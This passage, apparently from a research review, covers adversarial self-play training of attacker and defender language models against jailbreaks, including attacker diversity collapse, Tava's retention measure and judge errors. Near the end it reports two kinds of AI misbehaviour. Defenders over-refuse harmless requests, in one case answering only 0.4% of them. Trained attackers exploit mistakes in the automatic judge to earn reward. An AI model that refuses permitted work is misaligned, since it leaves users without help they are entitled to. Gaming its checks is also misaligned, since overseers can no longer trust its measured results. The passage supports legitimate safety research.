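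| No averaging of network weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker helped, most clearly on WildJailbreak, but the judge and the averaging mattered much more. With averaging, a running average of each network, instead of its newest version, generates the prompts and replies used in training. A defender trained against an attacker that had not been trained to win was still much more robust than Self-RedTeam's. The gap between the two methods is therefore poor evidence of how much varied or adaptive opponents contribute.

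### Attackers that narrow as they succeed

In work at Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender in alternation. As they report in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the attacker settled on a small set of framings, the kind of collapse OpenAI had seen with a single defender. The defender became good at resisting some fixed attacks, with attack success on HarmBench falling from 18.8% to 4.7%, but on DAN the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. The researchers suspect that training against such narrow attacks left the defender unprepared for unfamiliar ones.

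Two remedies that encourage more random word choices did not solve the problem. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other kept word choices random without changing the dominant strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest instead rewarding new strategies or training against a diverse pool of defenders.

They also found that an untrained attacker was a poor starting point. Resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so the defender soon dominated and had little left to learn from. The exploiters in TStarBot-X, the small-scale copy of AlphaStar's league, had similarly fallen behind their main agent.

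Two studies from November 2026 measured the narrowing directly. The first, Tava's *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), used three training runs of 12 rounds each. Each round updated the attacker twice and the defender once, and the attacker's only reward was for successful attacks.

Tava's measure, attack diversity retention, compares the attacker with its untrained self. For each of 26 test requests, the attacker writes eight attacks. A separate network, the encoder, turns each attack into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Let d_b(u) be the average distance between pairs of attacks on request b after u updates. Then

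retention(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0).

A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training. In the first run, the average distance fell from 0.221 to 0.143 over 24 updates, a retention of about 0.64.

In a final check on fresh attacks, the three runs had retention of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. By then, the first attack succeeded against the untrained defender on 85%, 58% and 77% of requests, up from at most 4%. Two of the runs became more varied at first, with retention as high as 1.66, before they narrowed.

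Some of the decline comes from the measure, because the attacks grew longer during training and longer texts tend to have more similar encodings. Comparing only attacks of similar length raises the three figures to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Retention also measures behavioural diversity, so it doesn't show whether two attacks exploit the same weakness. The transfer test with nine defenders could at least partly detect this.

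In the follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause by changing one part of the setup at a time.

| Setup | Retention after 12 attacker updates | After 24 | Share of attacks that succeed after 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67% |
| Updated defender | 0.891 | 0.552 | 84% |
| Updated defender, slower-learning attacker | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53% |

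Updating the defender delayed the narrowing by about six attacker updates but did not prevent it. Slower attacker progress only partly explains the delay, because retention also differed at similar success rates. When 40% to 50% of attacks were succeeding, retention averaged 0.93 with the updated defender and 0.68 with the frozen one. Once success passed 70%, the two averages were nearly equal.

Tava traces the narrowing mainly to the reward. The attacker writes 16 attacks on each training request, and the method compares each result with the group's average:

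advantage = (result − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four of the 16 attacks succeed, each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the successful attacks more likely, and the formula does not favour new kinds of success over familiar ones. From the first update, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole, and new attacks that resembled earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often. Repeated updates would probably concentrate the attacker on a few patterns, though Tava did not test this by changing the reward.

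Each setup was run only once, and chance had a large effect early on. After two updates, before any difference in setup had taken effect, retention already differed by 0.16 between the runs with frozen and updated defenders. The defender also learned little each time, from about 12 small optimisation steps. A defender that learned faster might keep the attacker varied for longer.

That could partly explain why Liu and colleagues found that self-play preserved variety. Their defender changed continually, and their attacker worked from 26,000 different requests, while Tava's attacker reused 96. They also rewarded the attacker for staying faithful to each request. The results are compatible, but they suggest that a learning defender is not enough by itself to keep an attacker varied. Tava did not test a population of defenders, the remedy OpenAI reports.

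### Where the analogy with games fails

Game theory would predict this narrowing. An attacker needs only one winning attack against a given defender, just as paper is enough against an opponent who always plays rock. As in games, training needs strong attackers, and defenders need to be tested against new ones. Exploitability is harder to apply to language models because it depends on the payoffs, which here are chosen by the researchers. For example, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame assign different winners to the same conversation.

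Variety also serves a different purpose here than in rock-paper-scissors, where players move at the same time and a safe player has to mix its moves. A defender reads the prompt before it replies. Paulus and colleagues show that if the defender also knew whether the original request was harmful, its best reply to each prompt would not depend on the attacker's strategy. An ideal defender would then not need to mix its replies, and varied attacks would serve to cover prompts that the defender in training handles badly, as varied ring positions would for KataGo. A real defender has to guess the intent, so when attackers and ordinary users write the same ambiguous prompt, the right reply depends on how often each group sends it.

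Judges also make mistakes. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B had an attack success rate of 86% on WildJailbreak in Liu and colleagues' tests and 70% in those of Paulus and colleagues, who used a different judge and had it check for harm instead of refusal. Errors matter most when attacks rarely work. If 2% of attacks succeed and the judge wrongly flags 3% of the safe replies, the measured rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03, or 4.9%, and most of the apparent successes are false.

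Training also pushes an attacker toward errors in the automatic check, because a false success earns the same reward as a real one. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases in which the check marked a reasonable reply as a failure. Liu and colleagues tested for the opposite problem, in which a defender merely learns to satisfy its judge. Their gains held up when they trained with one judge and evaluated with another, which makes that explanation less likely.

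Finally, a language model has to be useful as well as safe, whereas a Go program only has to win. A model that refused every request would resist all jailbreaks but be useless. Liu and colleagues applied an existing defence called LLM-LAT to Llama 3.1 and almost eliminated harmful replies, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered in one test fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. AdvGame's Llama defender answered 69.9% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, down from 98.8%, although on a second set it answered slightly more than before. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities and became no more likely to refuse legitimate requests.
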